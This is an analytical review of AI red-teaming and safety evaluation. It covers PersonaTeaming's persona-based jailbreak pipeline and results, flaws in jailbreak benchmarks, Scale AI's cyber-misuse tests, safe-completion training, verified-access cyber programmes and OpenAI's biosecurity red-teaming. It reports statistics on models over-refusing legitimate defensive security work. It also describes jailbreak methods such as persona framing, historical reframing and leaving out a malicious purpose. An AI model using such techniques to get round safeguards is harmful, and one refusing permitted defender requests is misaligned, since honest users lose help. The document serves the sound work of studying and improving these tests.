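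GPT-4o-mini judged both the training answers and the final HealthBench answers, so part of rubric training's 31% relative gain over a single overall rating could come from learning what this judge prefers. A version of the experiment with science prompts helps check this, because its test, GPQA Diamond, is multiple choice and hardly needs a judge. Rubric training still beat the overall rating there, but by at most 7% in relative terms. That smaller gain is harder to attribute to the judge's preferences, but the two tests differ too much for the gap between 31% and 7% to measure the judge's influence.

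The same study compared rubrics written by experts with rubrics written by a model, which provides some of the evidence missing from Surge AI's experiment. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9 |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
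| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than those written by a model that had been given a good reference answer. Those answers substituted for the experts' guidance, so the result doesn't show that experts are unnecessary. It suggests that a developer might get similar results by having experts write or approve the answers and a model write the rubrics. This might not hold for office tasks with dozens of competing requirements.

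In this setting, the score was 37.2% with or without criteria that describe mistakes to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model writing a rubric cannot easily predict which mistakes another model will make. Failures recorded by red-teamers could supply that information, but the study did not try this.

### Human grading and ordinary tasks

Blind marking by people can catch errors that several model judges share, but only if the markers see answers written after training. The verifier scored 0.728 on a fixed set of answers. Training pushes a model towards answers the verifier wrongly accepts, so the verifier may become less accurate as training continues. Shan and Shao likewise suggest watching for rubric scores that diverge from human preferences.

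Human grading of responses to difficult prompts would still miss the harm that Kaushik's team found, because it appeared on ordinary questions. RIFL's three main tests all measure instruction-following, so they can't rule out losses in factual accuracy, mathematics or simple requests. Adding such tasks to the final test would reveal a loss but not its cause. To find the cause, a developer could repeat the randomised design with modern prompts, assigning some specialists at random to write prompts that defeat the model and the rest to write what they would normally ask. The developer would then train one copy of the model on each set, using the same number of prompts.

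## PersonaTeaming: simulated experts that write safety tests

People wrote every prompt in AdvancedIF. Writing prompts by hand is slow and expensive, and in safety tests it also exposes the writers to distressing material. PersonaTeaming, a method from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, has a language model write the prompts while playing a character, such as a political strategist. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first tested the method on a single target model. In May 2026, Deng and colleagues extended the test to six models and observed 11 practitioners using the method.

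Adding expert personas to an existing attack method raised its average success rate from 15.3% to between 21.0% and 25.7%. Personas based on ordinary users made little difference. Simulated expertise may not have caused the gain, because the most successful persona may have relied on a trick the existing method already used, and the same model wrote the prompts and judged the answers.

### How the method writes a prompt

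PersonaTeaming builds on RainbowPlus, an automated red-teaming method. RainbowPlus starts from a seed prompt, a plain harmful request, and has a model rewrite it for a given category of harm and style of attack, such as deliberate misspelling. PersonaTeaming adds a character to those instructions:

1. Take a seed prompt from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for safety testing.
2. Generate a persona to suit the seed, either an expert or an ordinary user.
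3. Score how well the new persona and the current one fit the seed, from 0 to 1.
4. Keep the persona with the higher score.
5. Rewrite the seed as that persona might put it.
6. Send the rewritten prompt to the target model.
7. Ask a judge model whether the answer is unsafe.

Suppose a seed prompt is a request for health misinformation. The current persona, a yoga instructor, scores 0.6 for fit, and the generator proposes a retired journalist, who scores 0.8. The journalist replaces the yoga instructor, and the rewritten prompt might present the request as research for a newspaper column. The new persona also replaces the current one when their scores are tied. Deng and colleagues found that this rule stopped the search from settling on a single persona.

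The fit score is GPT-4o's prediction, based on the persona's background, behaviour and skills and on whether it offers a fresh angle. The method chooses personas without considering the target's answers, so it doesn't learn which ones work. A persona could score 0.9 for fit and never draw an unsafe answer. Comparing fit scores with later success rates would show whether the scoring step is useful, but neither paper reports that comparison.

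PersonaTeaming's simulated experts are experts only in a loose sense. The physicians who wrote HealthBench Professional's red-team items knew what a good answer contained, but a simulated expert adds only a way of speaking and a reason for asking. All the knowledge comes from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o doesn't know that two drugs interact dangerously, asking it to play a pharmacist won't help it write a test about that interaction.

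### Nine ways to write the prompts

Deng and colleagues compared nine conditions. The baseline was RainbowPlus with no persona. Four conditions each added one persona that the researchers had written: two experts (a political strategist and a historian who promotes revisionist views) and two ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). Two more generated new personas during the run, either experts or ordinary users. The last two were ablations, which kept the generated personas but dropped RainbowPlus's categories and attack styles to see what those parts contributed.

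All conditions used the same selection of up to 150 seeds. The targets were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and two sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5. In the original GPT-4o experiment, each condition ran for 200 rounds of ten rewritten prompts, or 2,000 prompts.

The table gives averages over the six targets. A diversity score of 0 means the prompts all use the same words, and 1 means they have no words in common.

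| Condition | Attack success rate (%) | Rounds with at least one success (%) | Word diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus, no persona | 15.3 | 58.2 | 0.59 |
| + political strategist | 21.0 | 67.7 | 0.50 |
| + historical revisionist | 25.7 | 78.0 | 0.54 |
| + stay-at-home mother | 14.3 | 54.5 | 0.53 |
| + yoga instructor | 13.3 | 55.3 | 0.61 |
| + generated experts | 22.3 | 62.2 | 0.63 |
| + generated ordinary users | 16.0 | 60.8 | 0.67 |
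| Generated experts alone | 19.0 | 57.0 | 0.51 |
| Generated ordinary users alone | 14.2 | 56.8 | 0.44 |

For five conditions, the average diversity in the paper's summary doesn't match its results for individual models, so the last column uses averages recalculated from those results. All five recalculated averages are lower, but the same conditions still beat the baseline.

Three conditions had lower attack success than the baseline, and all three used personas of ordinary users. In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, every persona added to RainbowPlus raised the success rate on GPT-4o, but the yoga instructor persona had at least one success in only 40% of rounds, compared with 44% for the baseline.

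The generated experts' result falls between those of the two handwritten experts, so generating and scoring personas did not beat a well-chosen handwritten one. The generated experts produced more varied prompts, which helps a tester who doesn't know in advance which persona will work. In the ablations, both kinds of generated persona had less success without RainbowPlus's categories and styles, which suggests that personas work best alongside them.

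Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive and matching skills make an attack succeed, while everyday details such as age and family make prompts more varied. The average results fit this explanation, but the expert and ordinary personas differ in many ways. Giving the yoga instructor a motive and changing nothing else would test it more directly.

### Was it the expert or the historical setting?

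The historical revisionist had the highest average success rate, but its advantage varied greatly between targets. These are attack success rates in per cent:

| Target | No persona | Historical revisionist | Generated experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 28 | 23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 29 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 10 | 23 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 19 | 31 | 28 |
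| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 22 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 21 | 25 |

The 2025 paper's headline improvement of up to 144% comes from the best persona, the historical revisionist, on GPT-4o, the only model tested at the time. Across all six targets, the same persona's improvement was 68%, and on each Gemini model it was only 3 percentage points. Gaps this small could be due to chance. With 2,000 prompts per condition, the margin of error on a difference between two rates near 12% is about 2 points if the prompts are independent, but it could be as much as 6 points if the ten prompts in a round tend to succeed or fail together.

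The 17-point gain on GPT-4o wasn't due to chance, but it might be due to the historical setting rather than the persona itself. The revisionist persona often moved requests into the past, as one of RainbowPlus's existing attack styles already did. The words that best distinguished the baseline's successful prompts from its failures were also mostly about history. The persona may therefore have raised the success rate by using an effective style more often, which a tester could do without a persona. Comparing the revisionist with a baseline that always uses the historical style would separate the two explanations.

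The stay-at-home mother persona beat the baseline only on GPT-4o and the larger Qwen model, and did worse than the baseline on all three smaller models. The low average for ordinary users therefore also needs a different explanation from the one in the 2026 paper, which attributes it to weaker effects on the more robust models and describes these personas as effective on smaller ones.

All six targets date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models, so the success rates are poor estimates of how vulnerable current models are.

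### What the diversity scores measure

A method that finds one successful prompt and repeats it with small changes can have a high attack success rate without revealing anything new. The ablation with ordinary users came close to this on the larger Qwen model. Its success rate was 21%, twice the baseline's, but its word diversity was only 0.10 because the prompts were near copies of the seed prompts.

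The main diversity score is 1 minus Self-BLEU, which measures how many words the prompts share. "Write a handover note for bed four" and "Draft a shift summary for bed four" share four of their seven words, so a simple version of the score for this pair is 3/7, or 0.43, even though the task is the same. "Should the nurse call the doctor?" and "Should the doctor call the nurse?" would score 0, although they are different questions. The score can detect copying but is a poor measure of whether prompts test different weaknesses.

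Deng and colleagues therefore added two measures based on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Let $e(p)$ be the embedding of a successful prompt $p$, and $s$ the seed it came from. The difference

$$d=e(p)-e(s)$$

represents how the rewriting changed the seed. The first measure is the average distance between these differences over all pairs of successful prompts. The second replaces the seed with the most similar prompt that failed, to capture the small change that may have turned a failure into a success.

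The seed-based measure correctly gives a low score when the rewriting barely changes the seeds, because every $d$ is then close to zero. On the larger Qwen model, it fell to 0.84 for the ordinary users alone, from 1.68 for the baseline. But it can miss the opposite problem. If the method turned every seed into the same prompt $p$, the difference between two of the changes would be

$$[e(p)-e(s_1)]-[e(p)-e(s_2)]=e(s_2)-e(s_1).$$

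The measure would then reflect how varied the seeds were, and could be high even if the method had written only one prompt. On the same model, the generated experts alone scored 1.63, nearly as high as the baseline, although their word diversity fell to 0.35.

None of these measures counts distinct failures, which would require reading the unsafe answers and grouping those with the same cause. Neither paper reports doing this, or using the failures to train or repair a target model.

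### More attempts, more successes

An attack success rate can be the share of prompts that work or the share of goals for which at least one prompt works. The second figure rises with the number of attempts, even if the prompts don't improve. For independent attempts, $1-(1-p)^K$ gives these chances of at least one success:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 56 attempts | 90 attempts |
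|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 43% | 60% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 94% | 99% |

In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (May 2026), Morasso, Halimi and colleagues at IBM and Trinity College Dublin reported much higher attack success with personas than without, but the persona attacks also used more queries. Extra attempts can raise the success rate even when the prompts are no more effective. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, a method that gets 90 attempts at each goal will appear about 17 percentage points better than one that gets 56.

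The formula is only a guide, because real attempts are rarely independent and some goals are harder than others. For example, if half the goals have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but after 90 attempts a method would succeed on about 42% of goals instead of 60%. Two methods with the same average can therefore have different success rates after many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found this when they made a model's answers more random. At most settings, a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time on average. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts kept rising as randomness increased, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

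PersonaTeaming's main success rate counts individual prompts, so extra attempts don't inflate it. The choice of measure makes a large difference. On GPT-4o, 11% of the baseline's prompts succeeded, but 44% of its rounds had at least one success. If the ten prompts in each round were independent, 69% of rounds would have had one, so the successes must have clustered in certain rounds.

On GPT-4o, the generated experts raised the share of successful prompts from 11% to 23%, but the share of rounds with at least one success rose only from 44% to 47%. They mostly produced more successes in about the same number of rounds. Successful rounds had an average of about 2.5 successes with the baseline and about 4.9 with the generated experts. This helps a developer who needs many training examples, but is less useful to one looking for new weaknesses. The historical revisionist raised both the share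 of successful prompts and the share of successful rounds, which reached 78%.

The number of attempts can even reverse the ranking of two attack methods. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared attack methods on small open models. Against Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites a request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that puts the request into a fixed science-fiction template succeeded on 32%. However, the rewriting method could draw up to 25 answers per request, while the template got one. When the researchers allowed both methods up to five answers, the rewriting method fell to 16% and the template rose to 66%. This change also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

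They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no attack technique. A model judge found no successes when each request got one try. With 100 tries each, it counted at least one success for 50% of the requests, though an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. An attack that gets many tries therefore needs to succeed more often than the plain request repeated as many times. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that many published attacks would not. Their repeated plain requests to Llama 2 had a success rate of 83%, while most of the attack methods in an earlier study scored below 60% with a similar number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate.

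### GPT-4o as both writer and judge

In PersonaTeaming, GPT-4o generated the personas, scored their fit, rewrote the prompts and judged the answers to them. It was also the target in one of the six tests. A blind spot in GPT-4o could therefore affect several steps. For instance, if it doesn't recognise a certain kind of harm, it is unlikely to write a prompt that elicits that harm or to flag it in an answer.

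Using GPT-4o as both prompt writer and target may also have helped the attacks, because GPT-4o could write prompts that suit its own weaknesses. The revisionist persona brought its largest gain on GPT-4o, but it also added 12 or 13 points on the Qwen models, so the shared model can't be the main explanation.

Errors in judging are a more serious concern. Deng and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their judge was imperfect and proposed checking it against human labels, but the 2026 paper doesn't report such a check. Even with one judge for every condition, the comparison could be distorted if the judge makes more errors in one condition than in another. Suppose 10% of answers are unsafe in both the baseline and the revisionist condition, and the judge correctly flags 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 7% of the safe answers in the baseline and 18.6% of the safe answers about history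 in the revisionist condition, the measured rates would be 15.3% and 25.7%, and the judge's errors would account for the entire difference.

There is no evidence that the errors were this large, but the historical setting makes it worth checking. An account of how smugglers avoided the police a century ago may look unsafe but give no practical help today. Rewriting can also turn a harmful request into one that a model may reasonably answer. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar fault in another test's set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Of the ten about political activity, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were acceptable.

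In an extreme example, Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a check for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% according to a model judge that looked for a specific and convincing answer. Switching from the phrase check to the judge moved the attack from first to last among eight. Of 50 sampled answers, 31 were just the request translated back into English.

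False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe answers. A judge that is accurate enough for single answers may therefore be unreliable when a single success among many attempts decides the result.

### What 11 practitioners did with the method

Deng and colleagues also built an interface that lets people write their own personas and edit the resulting prompts. They recruited 11 people who test AI systems in industry through their own contacts. Each participant spent about 10 minutes rewriting seeds by hand, 10 minutes using fixed categories and attack styles, and 30 minutes using the persona interface.

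All but one participant wrote a persona based on themselves, usually including their hobbies. When they invented someone else, they wrote more about skills and expertise and were more willing to push towards harmful content. One explained that writing as "I" felt too close. Inventing characters may therefore make the work less distressing, though the prompts may be less like what real users would write.

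Every participant was surprised by the prompts generated from their own personas, which took directions they said they would not have thought of. Several used the interface's suggestions to get past repetitive ideas, though they did not follow the suggestions exactly. One thought most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member of it. Another wanted a journalist persona to reflect a real journalist's aims, such as protecting sources, instead of only changing the wording. Participants broadly agreed that the tool should not replace human red-teamers, although two considered it a cheap alternative when no people are available.

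Participants who edited the generated prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.94), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68, interval −0.91 to −0.14). Deng and colleagues suggest that testers should spend their time refining prompts instead of writing personas. This may be good advice, but a study of 11 people is weak evidence for it. Participants had to split the same half hour between the two activities, and those whose attacks were going well may have been more likely to keep editing. Deng and colleagues also report that one participant had no successes, but say elsewhere that the same person got past the model's safeguards.

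The study can't show that personas made the participants better red-teamers. Everyone used the persona interface last, after practising with the other two methods, and had three times as much time with it as with either of the others.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A better test of PersonaTeaming would give every method the same seeds, targets, model settings, number of queries to the target, stopping rule and definition of success. PersonaTeaming would still make extra calls to GPT-4o to generate personas and score their fit. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting those calls too, and showing how success changes as the number of attempts grows.

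The final judge should be a different model from the one that writes the prompts. People should check a sample of its verdicts in each condition without knowing which method produced the answer. They should also check that each rewritten prompt still asks for something harmful. Several complete runs would show how much of a small difference comes from chance.

Two further controls would help isolate the persona's effect. One is to give the plain seeds as many attempts as the attack method gets. The other is to replace the persona with irrelevant text of similar length, as in tests of assigned roles. If the irrelevant text works as well as the political strategist persona, the simulated expertise isn't responsible for the gain.

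None of this would establish whether a simulated expert can substitute for a real one. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had not designed the method to imitate how real red-teamers behave. To find out how close it comes, researchers could give real and simulated political consultants the same seeds and number of attempts, then have other specialists compare the failures each group found. Failures that only the real consultants found would be the most useful result, because they would show a developer where it still needs to hire human experts.

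## Scale AI's cyber tests: telling defenders from attackers

PersonaTeaming's characters often gave the target model a reason to answer. Real users can do the same by claiming to be penetration testers, specialists whom companies hire to attack their own systems. A user's job shouldn't change the correct answer to a factual question, but it might change the right response to a request for working attack code. Penetration testers use such code in their ordinary work and criminals use it to do harm, but a chat model usually can't check who is asking.

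In November 2026, Scale AI published the results of 1,849 prompts that tried to get models to help with cyberattacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the most permissive of six models gave an unsafe answer to 44% of them, and the two strictest to under 1%. These rates don't measure how often the models refused legitimate requests.

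### Why a claimed role is weak evidence

Defenders and attackers often make the same requests in the same words. For example, a security team runs a port scan to find a network's open entry points and close them, while a criminal runs the same scan to find a way in.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, show that when a model relies on a request's stated purpose, an attacker can get its help simply by leaving out the malicious purpose. They gave three frontier models two requests for the same actions on a company's cloud storage, one with an openly malicious introduction and one without. All three models refused the first request and complied with the second, even though security experts had judged that the actions would carry out core steps in stealing passwords and keys.

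How much a claim of authorisation should count depends on how often each kind of user makes it:

$$\frac{P(\text{attacker}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{defender}\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{defender})}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{attacker})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{defender})}.$$

If attackers and defenders make the claim equally often, the last fraction is 1 and the claim is not evidence either way. Suppose instead that 1 user in 100 is an attacker, and that 30% of attackers claim to be authorised but only 6% of defenders do. Then about 5% of the people who make the claim are attackers. The claim is a slight reason for suspicion, but a model that refused everyone who made it would turn away about 20 honest users for every attacker.

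Real defenders do seem to rarely mention their authority. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, analysed 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending live systems against professional attackers in a competition. The refusal rates imply that only about 6% of the prompts mentioned authorisation, the competition or something similar.

All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was an over-refusal. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, with 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, which means making a system harder to attack. A program searched for typical phrases and counted both outright refusals and vague answers, so some of the students may have received partial help.

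Models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. Claims of legal authority also drew more refusals in the tests of small models. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. To test this, they reworded the refused prompts without the claim, and the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may come from asking again, because a model that refuses once may answer on a second try. They also report a 50% refusal rate for prompts that combined a claim of authorisation with words such as "exploit", but this is very weak evidence because the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

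These models are old, but newer ones also react strongly to wording. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) found that refusals depended almost entirely on how the user phrased the request, not on the kind of system the agent was about to act on.

### Scoring the request and the answer separately

People wrote all 1,849 of Scale's prompts, each as a single message. The set covers eight kinds of attacker capability, from gathering information about a target to stealing data, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A prompt can signal its purpose, for example by asking about the user's own code or naming a victim. Scale's graders treat a claim to be a penetration tester as a possible cover story and score what the prompt asks for.

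Under Scale's scoring rules, graders rate the request before they read the answer, so that the answer doesn't affect how malicious the request seems. They then rate the answer by how much the user would still have to do to cause harm. A user given working code only has to find a target, but one given an explanation must also write the code.

The following table applies these rules to two requests. Scale grades failures from P0 (critical) through P1 (high) to P2 (medium).

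| Request | Model refuses | Model explains a method | Model supplies a working attack tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants to check their own code | Over-refusal | Acceptable help | Unsafe help, medium (P2) |
| User names a victim | Correct refusal | Unsafe help | Unsafe help, critical (P0) |

With scores for both the request and the answer, a developer can see whether to make the model stricter or more willing to help. Scoring only the answer would rate both refusals in the table as equally good, and scoring only the request would not distinguish a refusal from a working attack tool.

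The medium finding in the first row is debatable. A developer checking their own code may have good reason to want a working scanner, and a model trained to avoid every such finding could become less useful to the people Scale wants it to help. Oathout and colleagues acknowledge that the line between helpful and harmful code must be drawn carefully, and recommend agreeing on it before testing starts.

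To check for over-refusal, Scale's testers also write four versions of a prompt on one topic and see whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model that refuses all four is probably reacting to the topic alone. If it answers all four, it may be ignoring signs of harm.

### How far to trust the violation rates

Scale ran the test in September 2026. A model judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The most permissive model was an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It produced violations in 44% of its answers, or about 814. Every closed frontier model, available only through its developer's or a partner's service, stayed under 16%, and the two best produced at most 18 violations each.

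Judging errors could change these figures but probably couldn't explain the gap. If the judge caught 90% of the open-weight model's real violations and wrongly flagged 20% of its harmless answers, a measured rate of 44% would mean a true rate of about 34%. For the two best models, missed violations are the greater concern. If the judge caught only half of them, a true rate of almost 2% would be measured as under 1%.

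Like results on HealthBench Professional's red-team items, the rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet the problem. They may also understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because this test used single messages. Attackers can split a job into harmless-looking pieces or use a coding agent, which writes and runs programs. Oathout and colleagues advise testing models as coding agents and having cyber experts judge what the agent builds.

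Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, other companies and public bodies, so it benefits if people believe they need it. Independent results support the broad difference between open and closed models, although they come from different tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models gave much more harmful assistance after their safeguards had been trained away than closed models, which consistently refused. It found no similar trend for larger or newer models. Because people can remove these safeguards, even a low violation rate for an open-weight model would offer limited reassurance.

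A tracker launched by the safety company Gray Swan in December 2026 also found open-weight models generally more vulnerable, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But the tracker's relevant test checks whether models resist malicious instructions hidden in material they read. A model could resist those and still help a user who openly asks for attack code.

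### Safe-completion: judging the answer more than the user

OpenAI used to train its models to comply with or refuse a request depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. Its safe-completion training, used for GPT-5, focuses on whether the answer would be safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a technical question about igniting material used in fireworks. An older model, o3, fully answered a neutral version of the question but refused outright when a more suspicious wording asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the dangerous figures even when the wording was neutral. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

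The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, general guidance when the details would be dangerous, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each response a reward

$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy gets $s=0$, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A bare refusal might earn 0.1, because it is safe but hardly helpful, and safe general guidance might earn 0.6.

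When the two scores are multiplied, a high score on one can partly make up for a lower score on the other. A fully helpful answer with a minor violation could score $1\times0.7=0.7$, more than the completely safe guidance. How often training favours such answers depends on how sharply the safety score falls for small violations.

A user's stated intent still matters, but only when it is harmful. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should then refuse even general information that it would otherwise give. This is reasonable because honest users have little reason to say they want to cause harm, while attackers have an obvious reason to invent a harmless purpose.

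#### What OpenAI's experiments found

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, generating four answers per prompt and using another model to judge them. Safe-completion made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same for harmless and malicious requests overall. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

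The judge also rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. The average rose by more than a point for malicious requests but only slightly for harmless and dual-use ones, including dual-use requests from defenders. A flat refusal gets 1 on this scale and a response that offers suitable alternatives can get 3, so much of the gain for malicious requests may reflect more useful refusals.

Safety gains were larger from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, at 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completion may not account for the whole improvement. On a set of 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

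Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. In the matched pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The reviewers used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are a useful check on the model judge. But OpenAI chose them for their record on office work, not for security expertise, and a layperson could easily miss a detail that makes an answer dangerous. OpenAI also designed and ran all these experiments.

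#### What honest users still lose

A security professional who needs exact details may still not get them, because the model withholds them based on what anyone could do with them. General guidance can also be harder to recognise as a refusal, so an inexperienced defender might follow it without realising that the model left out a necessary step.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals. This could make it clearer to users that the model has declined, though it would not give defenders any of the restricted information.

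Neither approach reliably stops attackers who divide a job into several requests, because each answer can be safe by itself even when the answers together enable an attack. Linder and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own framework, which judges requests by their technical content, and recommend additional controls that assess several requests together.

### Access for verified professionals

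When a penetration tester needs working attack code, the developer has to either refuse a legitimate user or find better evidence of legitimacy than a claim in the prompt. In February 2026, OpenAI began offering wider access to verified users. It acknowledged in *Trusted access for cyber* that its safeguards could affect developers and security professionals doing legitimate work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that by April OpenAI was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests.

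Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that defenders still commonly complained about high refusal rates. That month, OpenAI introduced two tiers in its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks such as penetration tests. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* lists the conditions, including identity checks, legal declarations, monitoring and restrictions on use. Since September, individual users have also needed a physical security key to log in.

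In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the company checks whether the model's actions match what the user is authorised to do, and by default accepts automated requests only from approved networks. Anthropic's Glasswing programme similarly gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block. For its general model, Fable 5, Anthropic uses separate classifiers that sort cyber requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless.

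Verification is better evidence than a claimed role because it makes lying harder. An attacker can easily type "I am a penetration tester", but a false identity takes effort to create and a real one can be traced. The laboratory can also monitor the account and close it. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

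But an identity check can't show what someone intends to do. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, a startup executive who looks for security flaws as a hobby, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. The model took two hours to find a flaw that could have let hackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. Justicz reported it, and the software's maintainers fixed it. His case is a good argument for admitting amateurs, but a dishonest user could have passed the same check and sold the flaw. The security keys make it harder to steal a verified account, but they don't stop its owner from misusing it.

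Stricter checks would exclude more attackers, but also more independent researchers and small organisations that can't easily prove their credentials. Cost is another barrier. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and model use to find several flaws. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. It also allows approved security companies to use its restricted models on behalf of customers. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, access stays with the security company, so the customer still depends on an outside company.

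Some security researchers object that these limits mostly hold back defenders, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Justicz also thinks OpenAI has made Daybreak Blue worse at finding flaws. The objection is strongest where open-weight models are nearly as capable as restricted ones. On a set of 70 narrow cyber tasks, AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched closed models released four or five months earlier. The testing company Vals reported a similarly small gap on simulated corporate networks, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An open model from DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks, and OpenAI's most advanced Daybreak model completed 81%.

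A lead of a few months can still help defenders if they use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally capable tools. That depends on how many defenders get access in time, and OpenAI says Daybreak includes only thousands of professionals.

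## ChatGPT agent: biologists' findings and the safeguards that followed

Outsiders can rarely follow the work of fixing the cause when a specialist gets an unsafe answer from a model, but OpenAI described that work in some detail when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The product could browse the web, run code and read files that a user had connected. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a public report on the tests and safeguards, OpenAI treated the product as having "High" biological capability, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this and chose the rating as a precaution.

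Before ChatGPT agent launched, 16 specialists tried to get dangerous help from it. They sent OpenAI 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded its internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either patched each of those 16 or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. This is good evidence that OpenAI dealt with its testers' reports, but weaker evidence that a new attack of the same kind would fail.

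### Who the testers were and what they could use

The 16 biologists belonged to OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside testers. Each had a doctorate relevant to biosafety and had helped with earlier biosafety tests for the company. They used a pre-release version of the normal web interface, with the model's trained refusals and early versions of its filters switched on. OpenAI does not say how many hours they worked.

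Other specialists tested a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts spent three to five hours with it and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly speed up people with laboratory experience, though its mistakes could also set them back by months. Two virologists from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, spent about 10 hours on similar work.

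Testing the helpful-only version shows what dangerous information the model can provide, and so how much protection the product needs. If the protected version gives a dangerous answer, the protection has failed.

### What counted as a serious finding

OpenAI gave the 16 testers rubrics describing harmful content, based on its analysis of how someone might misuse the product. Each tester chose a rubric and tried to score as high as possible on it. A submission could contain several conversations, which the tester judged together. OpenAI then scored the submissions with guidance from a subject expert. It did not publish its thresholds for a serious finding.

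| Submissions | Number |
|---|---|
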